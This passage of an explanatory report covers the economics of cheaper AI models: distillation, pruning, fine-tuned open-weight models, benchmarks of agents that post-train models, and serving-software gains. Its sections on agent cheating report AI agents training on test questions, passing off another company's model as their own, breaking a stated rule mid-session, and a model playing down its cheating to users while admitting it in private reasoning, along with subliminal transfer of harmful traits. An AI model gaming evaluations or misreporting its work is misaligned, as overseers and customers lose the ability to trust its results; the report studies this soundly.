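On-policy distillation can also reduce the number of tokens a model needs. In LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026), the developers used a teacher that reasoned more briefly than the student but was otherwise the same model. After training on a single server with eight chips, the student had learned to reason more briefly and performed as well as before.

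### When a teacher is worth having

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) tested when distillation beats ordinary pre-training. The team, mainly at Apple, trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They fitted a formula that predicted a student's next-token error to within about 1%.

The paper's total for computing has up to three parts: training the student, running the teacher over the student's training text, and training the teacher. A company that needs one small model and has no teacher does better to train the small model directly, because training a teacher for a single use always gave a worse result for the same total computing. Distillation is worthwhile if the teacher already exists or has other uses.

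A company that sells a flagship model meets this condition because its customers are already paying for the teacher model. Distillation is therefore an obvious way for it to build a cheaper model, although OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 does not say whether OpenAI trained Luna on Sol's outputs.

Even with a free teacher, ordinary pre-training caught up with distillation in every case, given enough text and computing, though this took longer for larger students. So developers who plan to train a small model on a hundred times the usual amount of text, as Pope thinks frontier companies do, may gain less from distilling during pre-training than a short experiment would suggest.

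Busbridge and his co-authors found that as a teacher model improved, its predictions became harder for a small student model to imitate, and eventually the student's error rose. They call this the capacity gap. A company's strongest model may therefore be the wrong teacher for its smallest one.

These experiments measured next-token prediction on English web text. They didn't test the reasoning skills that DeepSeek and Qwen distilled in post-training. For those skills, the alternative to distillation is an expensive search by reinforcement learning, and a teacher seems to help much more.

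### Cutting a finished model down

The student in distillation can be a new model or a pruned copy of the teacher. Pruning removes the parts of a trained model that contribute least. For example, engineers can run sample text through the model, measure how much a layer's output changes without each internal channel, and delete the channels whose absence changes it least. The pruned model makes more mistakes than the original, but distillation from the original recovers much of the lost accuracy. NVIDIA built its Minitron models this way.

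In *Puzzle*, Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024) used a search program to decide how much to remove from each layer. They started with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which relates tokens to one another, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The team allowed 6 versions of the attention part and 9 of the feed-forward part, ranging from keeping the original to removing it entirely. That makes 54 combinations per layer and about 10¹³⁸ possible models, far too many to test.

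Puzzle makes the search manageable by treating the layers separately. First it trains each replacement part to imitate the part it would replace, given the same input. The loss is the squared error divided by the error of a part that outputs only zeros, so 0 means perfect imitation. Because Puzzle trains the attention and feed-forward parts separately, it prepares at most 15 parts per layer, or 1,200 in total, instead of 4,320 pairs.

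Next the program estimates how much each replacement harms the model and how much time and memory it saves on a particular chip. Mixed-integer programming, a standard optimisation method, then picks one option per layer to find the best model within the engineers' limits. Because the parts were trained separately, errors in early layers can disrupt later ones, so a final round of distillation trains the assembled model as a whole.

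The resulting model has 51 billion parameters and fits on a single H100. It produces 2.17 times as many tokens per second as the original, which lowers the cost per token by 54% on the same hardware. It kept 98.4% of the original's accuracy across the benchmarks. The training used at most 45 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for the original, and needed none of the original training data.

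This costs little. Training a 51-billion-parameter student on 45 billion tokens, with a 70-billion-parameter teacher running alongside, takes about 2 × 10²² operations. An H100 running at 400 trillion operations a second would need about 14,000 hours, or $39,000 at $2.80 an hour. This rough estimate leaves out the library of parts, failed attempts and the engineers' pay.

People wrote the list of options here and a conventional optimiser chose from it, with no language model involved in the design. The saving per token was still larger than the 20% that OpenAI attributed to Sol's work on its serving software. The comparison slightly favours the optimiser, since OpenAI's software was presumably well tuned already, while Meta had not designed Llama for one particular chip. Even so, savings from AI agents should be compared with what ordinary search could have saved without them.

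### Harvey and Cursor

Companies that buy AI have begun to make cheaper models too. Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, fine-tuned Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese startup Moonshot. It worked with Fireworks AI, a company that trains and hosts open-weight models. The fine-tuned model was tested on 100 tasks from Harvey's own Legal Agent Benchmark, where a task counts as passed only if the work meets every criterion on an expert's list.

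| System | Tasks passed | Average share of criteria met | Cost of 100 tasks | Cost per task passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 11 | 86.3% | $75 | $6.82 |
| Kimi K2.6, fine-tuned | 15 | 87.6% | $84 | $5.60 |
| GLM 5.1 | 12 | 89.2% | $121 | $10.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 91.1% | $954 | $68.14 |

The fine-tuned Kimi passed 15 tasks for $84, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 14 for $954. The elevenfold saving came entirely from switching models, since Kimi cost only $75 before fine-tuning. Kimi passed four more tasks after fine-tuning, but with 100 tasks a difference of four could easily be luck. Its one-task lead over Opus means very little, especially as Opus met a larger share of the criteria.

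Kimi learned from its own answers rather than from Claude. Fireworks ran Kimi on the benchmark's other tasks, kept the answers that met the criteria, and trained the model on those. The new information came from the experts' marking lists, which showed which of Kimi's answers were good.

Harvey followed this with a larger project, described in its *Tenet Research Preview* of August 2026. Working with Fireworks AI, it trained the newer Kimi K3 using reinforcement learning on about 1,750 simulated legal jobs. The resulting model, Tenet, passed almost twice as many of the benchmark's unseen tasks as the original Kimi K3, a gain of nine percentage points. Fireworks AI put Tenet's cost at $5.92 per task, compared with $5.62 for the original.

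Cursor, a coding tool now called Grok Build, built its Composer models in a similar way. *A technical report on Composer 2* (Rush) describes further pre-training of Kimi K2.5 on a code-heavy data mix, followed by reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions. According to Cursor, earlier versions of Composer helped set up the practice environments for later ones.

The next version, Composer 2.5, costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, a tenth of the $5 and $25 that The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* lists for Claude Opus 4.6. A faster version costs $3 and $15, and is the default for interactive use, according to handyai's *Model Drop*. Users who keep that default therefore pay 40% less per token than they would for Opus, rather than 90% less.

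Outside tests support the claim that Composer 2.5 is good value. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Artificial Analysis ranked it third on its index of coding agents and second on cost per task. The newsletter handyai reports that it scored 69.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work. That is almost the same as Opus 4.7 (69.4%) but well below GPT-5.5 (82.7%).

Harvey and Cursor each took an open-weight model that was already cheap and improved it at one kind of work, rather than shrinking a larger model. Much of the saving is therefore due to Moonshot, which had paid to train the base model.

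### How much use pays for the training

To find how much traffic justifies a training bill, the same division applies as in the earlier $100 million example:

- break-even volume in millions of tokens = training bill ÷ (old cost per million tokens − new cost per million tokens)

Harvey trained Tenet on about 150 of NVIDIA's B300 chips over two months, or roughly 220,000 chip-hours. At an assumed $5 per chip-hour, this would cost $1.1 million, excluding the cost of lawyers' work on the training data, which Harvey calls crucial.

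The table below compares that bill with the $39,000 estimated for Puzzle. In the first two rows, the new model is assumed to cut the cost of producing a million tokens from $0.33, as in the earlier server example, to $0.15. In the last row, a customer stops paying $10 per million tokens for someone else's model and runs its own for $2.50.

| Who pays | Training bill | Saving per million tokens | Break-even volume |
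|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, small project | $39,000 | $0.18 | 217 billion tokens |
| Provider, large project | $1.1 million | $0.18 | 6.1 trillion tokens |
| Customer replacing a $10 model | $1.1 million | $7.50 | 147 billion tokens |

The example server produces about 630 billion tokens a year, so the small project pays for itself after four months of server time, while the large one takes almost ten years. The customer breaks even much sooner than the provider that spends the same amount, because the customer saves the seller's margin as well as the chip cost.

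That also puts the customer's saving at risk. If the seller cuts its price from $10 to $3 per million tokens, the saving shrinks to $0.50 and the break-even volume rises fifteenfold, to 2.2 trillion tokens. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% three weeks after launch, so such a cut is a real possibility during a two-month training project.

The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here* describes owning a model as turning "a variable cost into a fixed one". This is only half right, since Harvey still pays for every task Tenet runs. Tenet costs 30 cents more per task than the untrained Kimi K3, so it would never break even against that model on the formula above.

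The savings come from passing more tasks. If a gain of nine percentage points almost doubled the pass rate, the rate must have risen from roughly 10% to 19%. At those rates, the cost per passed task fell from about $56 to $31, and the savings would cover the chip bill after some 44,000 passed tasks, or 230,000 attempts.

A cheap model's failures can use up its savings. Suppose a firm tries the cheap model first and sends only the failures to the expensive one:

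- average cost per task = cheap model's cost + failure rate × expensive model's cost

The fine-tuned Kimi costs $0.84 and Opus costs $9.54, so at an 85% failure rate the average cost is $8.95, just 6% less than using Opus alone. At a 10% failure rate, the average would be $1.79, a saving of 81%. The formula also leaves out the cost of recognising a failure, which in legal work usually requires a lawyer.

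### What a student loses and what it inherits

Training a model on a narrow subject can damage skills it already had. Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter model on its internal documents. The model's score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 43%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 45%. Mixing ordinary conversations into the training data limited the damage but did not prevent it.

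The researchers then put the model trained on the mixture through a round of on-policy distillation, with the original model as the teacher. The distilled model scored 41% on company knowledge and 83% on instructions. A company can apparently specialise a model and recover most of the ability lost, provided that the company notices the loss and pays for another round of training.

Harvey found that Tenet's gains carried over to two legal tests from other companies, neither of which was used in its training. On the hardest questions in a test of professional reasoning, Tenet met 36.8% of the criteria, against 36.0% for the original Kimi K3, a difference Harvey calls statistically insignificant. The training made the model better at carrying out long legal jobs, but its knowledge of law stayed about the same.

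Part of Tenet's apparent lead on APEX Agents, a test by the data company Mercor, came from the software it ran in rather than from training. Harvey tested Tenet in its own software but compared the result with scores from Mercor's software. Kimi K3 without the extra training scored 58.8% in Mercor's software and 67.5% in Harvey's.

Cursor deliberately made Composer 2 a narrow model. Its co-founder Aman Sanger told Bloomberg that it "won't help you do your taxes", as The Decoder reported. That is a sensible trade-off for a coding tool, but it means that a low price for coding work is weak evidence about the price of general-purpose AI.

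Busbridge and his co-authors warn that a student also inherits its teacher's bias, even when its training text is unbiased, because the bias is in the teacher's probabilities.

A student model can also pick up traits from its teacher through data that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it generate only sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers named the owl as its favourite animal far more often than before. In a similar experiment, harmful tendencies passed from teacher to student even after the researchers had filtered out numbers with sinister associations. The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student started from different base models.

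Filtering the text is therefore a poor safeguard when a company trains a new copy of the same model on the old copy's answers. The risk should be lower for a smaller student model with its own pre-training, but a developer who wants to be sure has to test each student separately, which adds to fixed costs.

### When a student can surpass its teacher

A student model that only imitates its teacher should end up no better than the teacher. Most of the results fit this. DeepSeek's best student scored seven points below R1 on the AIME, and the small network from 2015 made seven more errors than the large one.

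Using several teachers can raise the limit on a student's performance. Hinton and his colleagues trained ten speech-recognition models of identical design and averaged their predictions. A single model of this design classified 58.9% of short sound segments correctly, while the ten together classified 61.1% correctly. A student of the same size, trained on the averaged predictions, reached 60.8% and cost a tenth as much to run as the group.

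Busbridge and his colleagues also found that some students predicted text better than the single teacher they learned from. The experiments included teachers smaller than their students. A capable student can sometimes learn the general pattern in a weak teacher's predictions without copying all of its errors.

The more practical way for a student model to surpass its teacher is to add information the teacher didn't have, such as the results of a program that checks mathematical answers or a lawyer's marking list. Kimi's gain on the legal benchmark, if it was real, came from this kind of filter. Guo and his co-authors didn't use reinforcement learning on their student models, but expected that it would improve them substantially. They also thought that going beyond existing abilities might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. A developer who does this has to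 pay for the search that others avoid by distilling.

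## Tests of AI agents that train and improve models

When no existing model can teach a student model what it needs, someone has to search for a training method that works, which takes researchers' time as well as computing power. Companies' accounts of handing this search to AI agents are hard to check, as the Luna run showed, so in 2026 several research groups tested agents on this work under controlled conditions, with fixed budgets and published scores. Some of the tests require only competent use of standard methods on a tiny model. Agents did much worse on another test, which requires a whole research paper.

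### Ten hours with one chip

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents could post-train small models. In each job, an agent had to raise the score of a base model, which has had only pre-training, on one benchmark. The agent got internet access and ten hours on a single H100 chip, but no starter code, training data or suggested settings. There were 28 jobs, one for each combination of four base models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and seven benchmarks. The benchmarks covered school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding, graduate-level science, creative writing, health advice and function calling, in which a model turns a request into a correctly written command for another program.

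In one job, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Google's Gemma 3 4B to write short Python programs. It found a public dataset, wrote a filter to remove anything that resembled the test questions, and started training on about 203,000 examples. The run was 38% complete when it hit a time limit after nearly six hours. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished a run, worked out why the trained model would not load, and used its last 48 minutes for another attempt with 30,000 examples. Gemma's score rose from 0% to 37.3%, and the agent's tokens cost $4.62.

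Claude Opus 4.6 was the best agent overall across the 28 jobs, raising the models' weighted average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The official versions of the same models, which their makers had post-trained for general use, averaged 51.1%, so Opus 4.6 closed 36% of the gap.

Much of that 36% was easy to get. The benchmark gives more weight to tests on which official post-training brought smaller gains:

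- weight of a test = 1 ÷ (official model's score − base model's score), scaled so that the weights add up to 1

One point on GPQA, the science test, therefore counts as much as three points on function calling. Opus 4.6 raised the average GPQA score from 8.5% to 25.5%, but GPQA is multiple choice, and random guessing scores 25%. Under the benchmark's weights, nearly a quarter of the agent's total gain came from raising the models to about the level of random guessing. Another third came from function calling, where the average rose from 1.5% to 75.9%.

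Base models can score below chance because they often give answers in the wrong format, regardless of what they know. Rank and colleagues expected that an agent could reach about 30% overall just by teaching the base models to follow instructions and format their answers. With a few worked examples in the prompt and no training, the base models averaged 18.1%. The models that Opus 4.6 trained averaged only five points higher.

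Agents did beat the official models in three of the jobs. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma to 89% on function calling, against 67% for Google's own version. On the same test, an agent trained SmolLM3 to 91%, against 84% for Hugging Face's version. The third win, 33% to 31% on GPQA, amounts to about nine questions out of 448 and could easily be luck. Google had built a general assistant, while the agent only had to improve one skill, even if the others got much worse. That may be an acceptable tradeoff for a company that wants a cheap model for one narrow job.

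Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). Only the Claude models tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage and with a method that DeepSeek had already made popular. Although the agents were free to try anything, they spent their effort on cleaning data and adjusting settings, writing up to ten versions of the same training script. In the terms of the earlier table, they adapted existing recipes but didn't invent any. Many also stopped with hours left.

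A full set of 28 jobs with Opus 4.6 cost $600–750 for tokens and up to $840 for chips, or a little over $50 per job in total. GPT-5.2's tokens for all 28 jobs cost less than $35, and its score of 21.4% was within the margin of error of the leader's.

### How the agents cheated

The rules barred agents from training on the test questions, changing the scoring software or submitting a different model from the one they had received. Rank and colleagues used a language model as a judge to read each agent's code and data. If the judge found a violation, they gave the run the untrained model's score. In one group of agents, the judge flagged five for training on test material, a total of 23 times. Opus 4.6, the best agent, received 12 of those flags in 84 runs.

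Some of the cheating was crude. MiniMax M2.5 loaded the whole GPQA test and repeated it ten times so that the model it was training would memorise it. After several failed attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted Alibaba's finished model as its own work and noted this in the script. Opus 4.6's cheating was harder to detect. It copied coding questions into its training data and added a suffix to the function names, leaving the logic unchanged. In other runs, it looked up which function-calling questions the model had failed and wrote training examples that targeted them.

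Early in one long session, GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote that it was not allowed to use an OpenAI account, supplied only for scoring, to generate training data. About four and a half hours later, after repeated failures, it did so anyway. The researchers think the rule had dropped out of the model's context window by then.

The same agent often trained on the function-calling test itself, because the public copy carries the misleading label "train". Its best result, the 89% that beat Google's score, was on that test. The judge did not void the result, but Rank and colleagues concede that the judge can miss violations, so the most quoted success in the study deserves some caution.

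### Scores under stricter rules

The benchmark's maintainers released version 1.1 in July 2026 to make cheating harder. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) list several official results under that version and add their own tests. The last column below shows how much of the gap between the base models and the official models each agent closed.

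| Agent's model | Who ran the test | Score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Rank and colleagues, original version | 23.2 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | Official, version 1.1 | 27.2 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Official, version 1.1 | 28.6 | 48% |
| Kimi K3 | Official, version 1.1 | 32.0 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Official, version 1.1 | 33.8 | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Gao and colleagues | 36.4 | 66% |

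Scores rose quickly within a year. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9. The leading agents have now passed the roughly 30 points that Rank and colleagues thought formatting alone could bring, so they must be improving the models in other ways too.

One of those ways is distillation, since the rules allow an agent to download a larger open-weight model and use it as a teacher. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did this in 10 of its 28 jobs, mostly for health advice and creative writing, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. Gao and colleagues warn that this fairly simple strategy can raise a score. A company that wants a cheaper model may not mind, because it gets the model either way, but the agent's success then depends on a teacher that somebody else paid to develop.

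### Teaching agents the trade

*AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) aims to improve the agents by writing down what experienced engineers know. The system gives an agent instructions and tools for preparing data, training, evaluating the result, and keeping a log to help plan the next attempt. It also requires the agent to use one standard training program, do a small trial before any large run, and read 15 random answers after each evaluation to decide whether the data, the training or the prompt format was at fault.

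With this help, GPT-5.4 rose from 23.2 to 26.9 on PostTrainBench. The weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained more, from 12.1 to 19.6. The researchers then removed one part of the help at a time on the jobs that used the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. On those jobs, GPT-5.4 scored 32.6 with all the help, 26.7 with none, and 20.2 with everything except the training tools. It is odd that removing only the tools lowered the score more than removing all the help, but each score is based on only seven jobs, so some of the difference may be chance. The safer conclusion is that much of what the agents lacked was ordinary know-how that people could write down for them.

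RSI-Dojo trained that skill into the model itself. Gao and colleagues built 281 practice tasks, mainly by having software search recent research papers for datasets and turn them into tasks. Stronger models worked through these, and the team trained two small open-weight models on 324 of the good sessions. The larger model is a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1 to 30.0, slightly above GPT-5.5's 27.8 in the same setup.

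This is distillation again, but here the student learns how to train models. It worked well on routine matters. Before the extra training, Qwen completed a valid training run in only 15 of the 28 jobs, and afterwards it did so in all of them. Its early gains usually came from fixes such as making the new model stop writing at the end of an answer. On competition mathematics it learned almost nothing, because the stronger models had rarely succeeded at those exercises, so it had few good sessions to copy.

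The result suggests that routine post-training does not need an expensive agent. But the trained Qwen worked on models much smaller than itself, and Gao and colleagues state that they have not tried to have it train its own successor.

### OpenAI's self-improvement index

OpenAI tests its models on similar work before release and combines the results in an index. The company published these scores for the GPT-5.6 family and its predecessor in July 2026:

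| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging OpenAI's research experiments | 68.3% | 67.8% | 50.8% | 50.0% |
| Writing kernels for OpenAI's own hardware | 61.1% | 49.2% | 22.4% | 29.3% |
| NanoGPT (faster training of a small language model) | 9.69% | 14.5% | 1.66% | 2.65% |
| PostTrainBench Lite | 50.3% | 51.5% | 29.6% | 38.8% |
| Overall index | 57.9% | 56.3% | 41.9% | 41.7% |

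The debugging test is the closest to daily research work. It uses 41 real faults from OpenAI's experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. An agent that finds such faults quickly also saves computing time, since a broken experiment uses as much of it as a working one.

The NanoGPT score is the share of training time that the agent removes:

- score = (original training time − new training time) ÷ original training time

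Terra's score of 14.5% means its version took 85.5% of the original time. The best human solution scores 72.38%, so it takes under 28% of the original time and runs about three times as fast as Terra's. People are still far ahead at this task, even though it involves a small model, a single chip and a clear target.

PostTrainBench Lite uses 12 of the original 28 jobs and halves the time to five hours. It scores each job from 0% (no improvement on the base model) to 100% (matching the official version). Terra beat Sol by 1.2 points here and by a clear margin on NanoGPT, at half the price per token. A 1.2-point lead on 12 jobs is too small to mean much, but it is surprising that Sol, the flagship, did not win. OpenAI's system card notes that models working at higher effort sometimes tune too narrowly to the evaluation and end up with a worse result, which may explain this. In tests by Rank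 and colleagues, GPT-5.1 Codex Max also scored lower at high effort (17.2) than at medium effort (19.7), although GPT-5.3 Codex did better with more effort.

The index is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not publish the weights with the scores, so the separate test results are more useful. The index puts GPT-5.5 and Luna level, but GPT-5.5 is four points ahead on a plain average of the four tests in the table. OpenAI also ran a fifth test, made up of data-science competitions. Including it with equal weight would not explain the tie, because Luna would have needed to score 105 out of 100.

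Even the separate scores depend on the software around the model. OpenAI measured GPT-5.5 at 38.8% on PostTrainBench Lite, while Gao and colleagues measured it at 53.0%, above OpenAI's figure for Sol, after giving it the AutoTrainess tools and a stock of downloaded datasets. The two teams also used different chips, so it is unclear which change raised the score. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a larger effect in another field. Without retraining, Sol's score on an ARC reasoning test rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens, when the software kept the model's earlier reasoning instead of discarding it.

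OpenAI did not repeat these self-improvement tests when it updated Sol and Luna in August. *GPT-5.6 August Updates* explains that the company skipped them because the new Sol performed much like the July version on other tests. OpenAI again placed both models below its "High" threshold for self-improvement.

### Open-ended research

PostTrainBench rewards an agent for using known methods well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on work that has no standard method. They gave agents two research questions from completed but unpublished research, then had the original authors review the resulting papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the reviewers rejected both papers. The team saw the same kinds of failure when it repeated the exercise with GPT-5.6 Sol in its "ultra" setting, which runs several agents in parallel.

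Two questions are a small sample, and researchers who have just answered a question may judge a different approach to it harshly. However, members of the Princeton project behind the study recorded their predictions before the runs, according to MINT Research.

These results seem to contradict the supervision experiment described earlier, in which Anthropic's agents outdid two researchers. The difference probably lies in the task. Anthropic's agents had a score to raise, so they could try many ideas and keep whatever worked. Writing a research paper offers no such score and requires deciding which experiment would settle the question and whether the evidence supports the claim.

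In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a small program called autoresearch. An agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the model predicts text better. Karpathy let it run for about two days on a project called nanochat. Of roughly 700 changes it tried, about 20 helped. Together, these changes cut the time needed to train a larger model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80 hours, or 11%.

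Karpathy, a well-known expert, wrote nanochat and had already tuned it by hand, so 11% is a respectable result. Most engineers would still call the agent's work tuning. The agent could test each change in five minutes, so it didn't need a theory of why the change should work.

### From one chip to a frontier run

Nobody tests whether an agent can train a frontier model from start to finish, because the test would cost as much as the model. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a LessWrong post, gives this as the reason for using a much smaller task, training an image classifier to 94% accuracy on one chip as fast as possible. The task is well defined, and people have already put some effort into it, so the agents have existing results to beat. Claude Fable 5 did best on speed and also bent the rules the most.

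Trial and error is cheap on small tasks, and agents rely on it heavily. In the PostTrainBench runs by Gao and colleagues, GPT-5.5 completed 522 rounds of training over the 28 jobs, about 19 per job, and only 21% of the rounds improved the result. Each round costs at most about $1.60 at H100 rental prices, so the failures hardly matter. A developer about to spend $100 million on one training run cannot try 19 versions of it, so it needs a person or system that can predict which version is likely to work.

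The share of attempts that help may be a better guide for that purpose than the final score. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needed only 202 rounds, and 49% of them brought an improvement, compared with 35% for the trained Qwen model. These rounds were on tiny models, but the results suggest that agents differ a good deal in how well they choose what to try, and that training can improve those choices.

Developers try out ideas on small models before they risk a large run, so an agent that speeds up the small experiments helps with real work. Karpathy's changes also carried over to a larger model. But that model was still small, and the result of Anthropic's supervision experiment did not carry over cleanly to its commercial models. OpenAI likewise credits Sol and Terra with real progress on NanoGPT, but says the task does not show an ability to "design, derisk, and operate frontier scale pretraining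 runs".

### What it costs to check the work

Agents that cheat or exaggerate create work for people, who have to review what the agents did. At a salary of $1 million a year, the figure used earlier, an hour of a researcher's time costs about $480. A PostTrainBench job with Opus 4.6 costs a little over $50, so an hour of careful review costs about nine times as much as the job.

A company could save money by reviewing only the attempts that seem to have worked, but cheating is concentrated among them. Suppose that six of 100 attempts produce a real improvement and three produce a false one because the agent trained on the test. The dishonest attempts are only 3% of the total but a third of the apparent successes. If the company sells one of the falsely improved models as a cheaper equal of the old one, its customers will discover that it is worse.

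Reading an agent's own report is not enough to tell whether it cheated. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Sol machine-learning tasks and told it to reach impossibly good scores. According to OpenAI's summary, Sol often played down its cheating in messages to the user while describing it as cheating in its private reasoning. Monitoring software that could read the reasoning caught misconduct much more reliably than software that saw only the actions. Developers can read that reasoning for their own models, but cheating is harder to detect for a customer who sees only the agent's actions and final report.

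Cheating also spoils the measurements that outsiders rely on. METR (2026) tried to estimate the longest software tasks that Sol can complete by itself, measured by how long they take humans. Excluding the attempts in which Sol cheated, the estimate was 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider this estimate robust, and instead based its judgement that Sol could not fully automate AI research on other benchmark scores and the general trend in AI.

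Automatic checks cost less than human reviewers, and the best ones cover more than the final score. In September OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings. The same caution applies to automatic judges, but even imperfect checks can be very useful. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen on three selections of the agents' sessions. On PostTrainBench Lite, it scored 26.1 when trained on sessions chosen only because the final model had improved, 30.7 on sessions chosen only for sound working habits, and 53.3 on sessions that passed both checks.

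## AI-written software that makes models cheaper to run

A company can also cut its costs by improving the software that runs its existing models. The parameters stay the same, so customers should get the same answers, but from fewer chips. A cheaper successor such as Luna has to be good enough to replace the old model, and for some work it isn't. Better serving software avoids that problem and also lowers the cost of running the flagship.

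The saving can be large because it applies to all the traffic. On the $24-an-hour server in the earlier example, a 20% saving is worth $4.80 an hour, or about $42,000 a year. A company with 1,000 such servers would save about $42 million a year. By comparison, Sol saved about $77,000 worth of labour on the Luna job.

### OpenAI's July 2026 report

OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) is the most detailed account of such work by a frontier developer. The engineering post covers four layers of the serving system. OpenAI published it on 29 July, the day before it cut the prices of Terra and Luna.

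| Layer | What Sol did | What people did | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load balancing | Looked for imbalances in traffic, tested routing strategies, tuned the rules | Analysed the traffic with Sol's help | Cost "dramatically reduced", no figure |
| Kernels | Rewrote production kernels, found work to skip or do in advance | Trained the model to write kernels, built checking tools | Serving cost down 20% |
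| Draft model | Designed and ran hundreds of experiments, launched and monitored training | Not described | Token-generation efficiency up by more than 15% |
| Serving settings | Helped to generate and test configurations for each workload | Used Sol to replace their own rules of thumb | No figure |

OpenAI uses the word "autonomously" for the kernel rewriting and for Sol's handling of faults during the draft model's training. It says engineers used Sol as a tool for load balancing and serving settings. OpenAI doesn't say in the post who approved the changes for release.

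The post also covers the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Changes to the harness, such as a default limit of 10,000 tokens on the output of any one tool, reduce the cost per task, but that part of the post doesn't mention any work by Sol.

### Keeping the chips busy

OpenAI balances load at several levels. It first sends a request to a region with spare capacity and suitable chips, then to one of many copies of the model, and finally divides the work among the chips and computing cores that run that copy. A mistake at any level leaves some hardware idle while the rest catches up.

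Suppose a chip has four cores and receives one long request of 10 units of work and three short ones of 2 units each. If the software always cuts a request into two equal pieces, two cores get 5 units each and the other two get 3, so the batch takes 5 units of time. If the software can instead cut the long request into pieces of 4, 2, 2 and 2, every core gets 4 units, and the chip does 25% more work in the same time.

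OpenAI had made a similar change three months earlier, according to its *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). Its systems used to split requests into a fixed number of chunks. The company's Codex agent analysed several weeks of traffic and wrote new rules for dividing the work, which raised token-generation speed by more than 20%. If the hardware stayed the same, that lowered the cost per token by about 17%. The July post gives no figure for load balancing, so the savings from the two rounds can't be compared.

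Google was using AI-written scheduling rules well before that. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a coding agent, built on the company's Gemini models, that found a better rule for Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule had been in use for over a year and recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. That is much less than OpenAI's 20%, which covers one model's output and started from a fixed rule. Google's gain applies to every kind of job in an enormous fleet that engineers had been tuning for years.

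Serving settings pose a similar problem. An operator has to choose a batch size, how to divide the model among chips and how to store the cached results of earlier tokens. The best choice for short chats may be bad for agents with very long histories. Ten settings with five options each would allow almost ten million combinations, so engineers used to rely on rules of thumb. With Sol, they could test configurations for each type of workload separately.

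NVIDIA's AI Configurator, a program that recommends settings based on predicted performance, applied the same correction factor of 0.8 to every workload, which made its recommendations worse. Pebble, a Google customer, used AlphaEvolve to find a better formula and reports a 56% reduction in the error of the performance predictions (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). How much money the better predictions save depends on how bad the old settings were.

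### Rewriting the kernels

A kernel is a low-level program that carries out part of a model's mathematics on a chip. Its speed often depends on how much data it moves. If one kernel adds a number to every entry in a large array and a second then sets the negative entries to zero, each reads the whole array from memory and writes it back, for a total of four transfers. A fused kernel reads the array once, does both steps and writes the result, for a total of two. The arithmetic is so simple that the transfers take nearly all the time, so the fused kernel takes about half as long.

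Sol rewrote OpenAI's production kernels in Triton and Gluon, two open-source languages for programming graphics chips that OpenAI maintains. It also looked for calculations that the system could do in advance, skip or run in parallel. OpenAI says these changes together cut end-to-end serving cost by 20%.

That is a lot for kernel work, because a faster kernel speeds up only its own share of the job:

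- overall saving = share of total time spent in the kernel × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up)

AlphaEvolve sped up a matrix-multiplication kernel by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. By the formula, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of the training time. To save 20% overall, Sol had to speed up either many kernels or the few that account for most of the cost. If kernels account for 90% of serving cost, they would have to run about 29% faster on average.

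Gains of that size are possible for a single kernel. AlphaEvolve sped up an implementation of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for the attention part of a model, by as much as 32.5%. A similar gain across a whole system is harder to get, and it depends heavily on how well optimized the software already was. OpenAI doesn't give the starting point for its 20% gain. Kernels for a newly released model can usually be improved more than kernels that engineers have tuned for a year. DeepSeek V4's hundredfold speed-up on AMD chips is an extreme example.

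### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding gets several tokens out of each pass through the main model's parameters, instead of the usual one, with the help of a much smaller draft model. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, set out the method:

1. The draft model writes k tokens, one after another.
2. The main model reads all of them in a single pass and calculates its own probabilities at each position.
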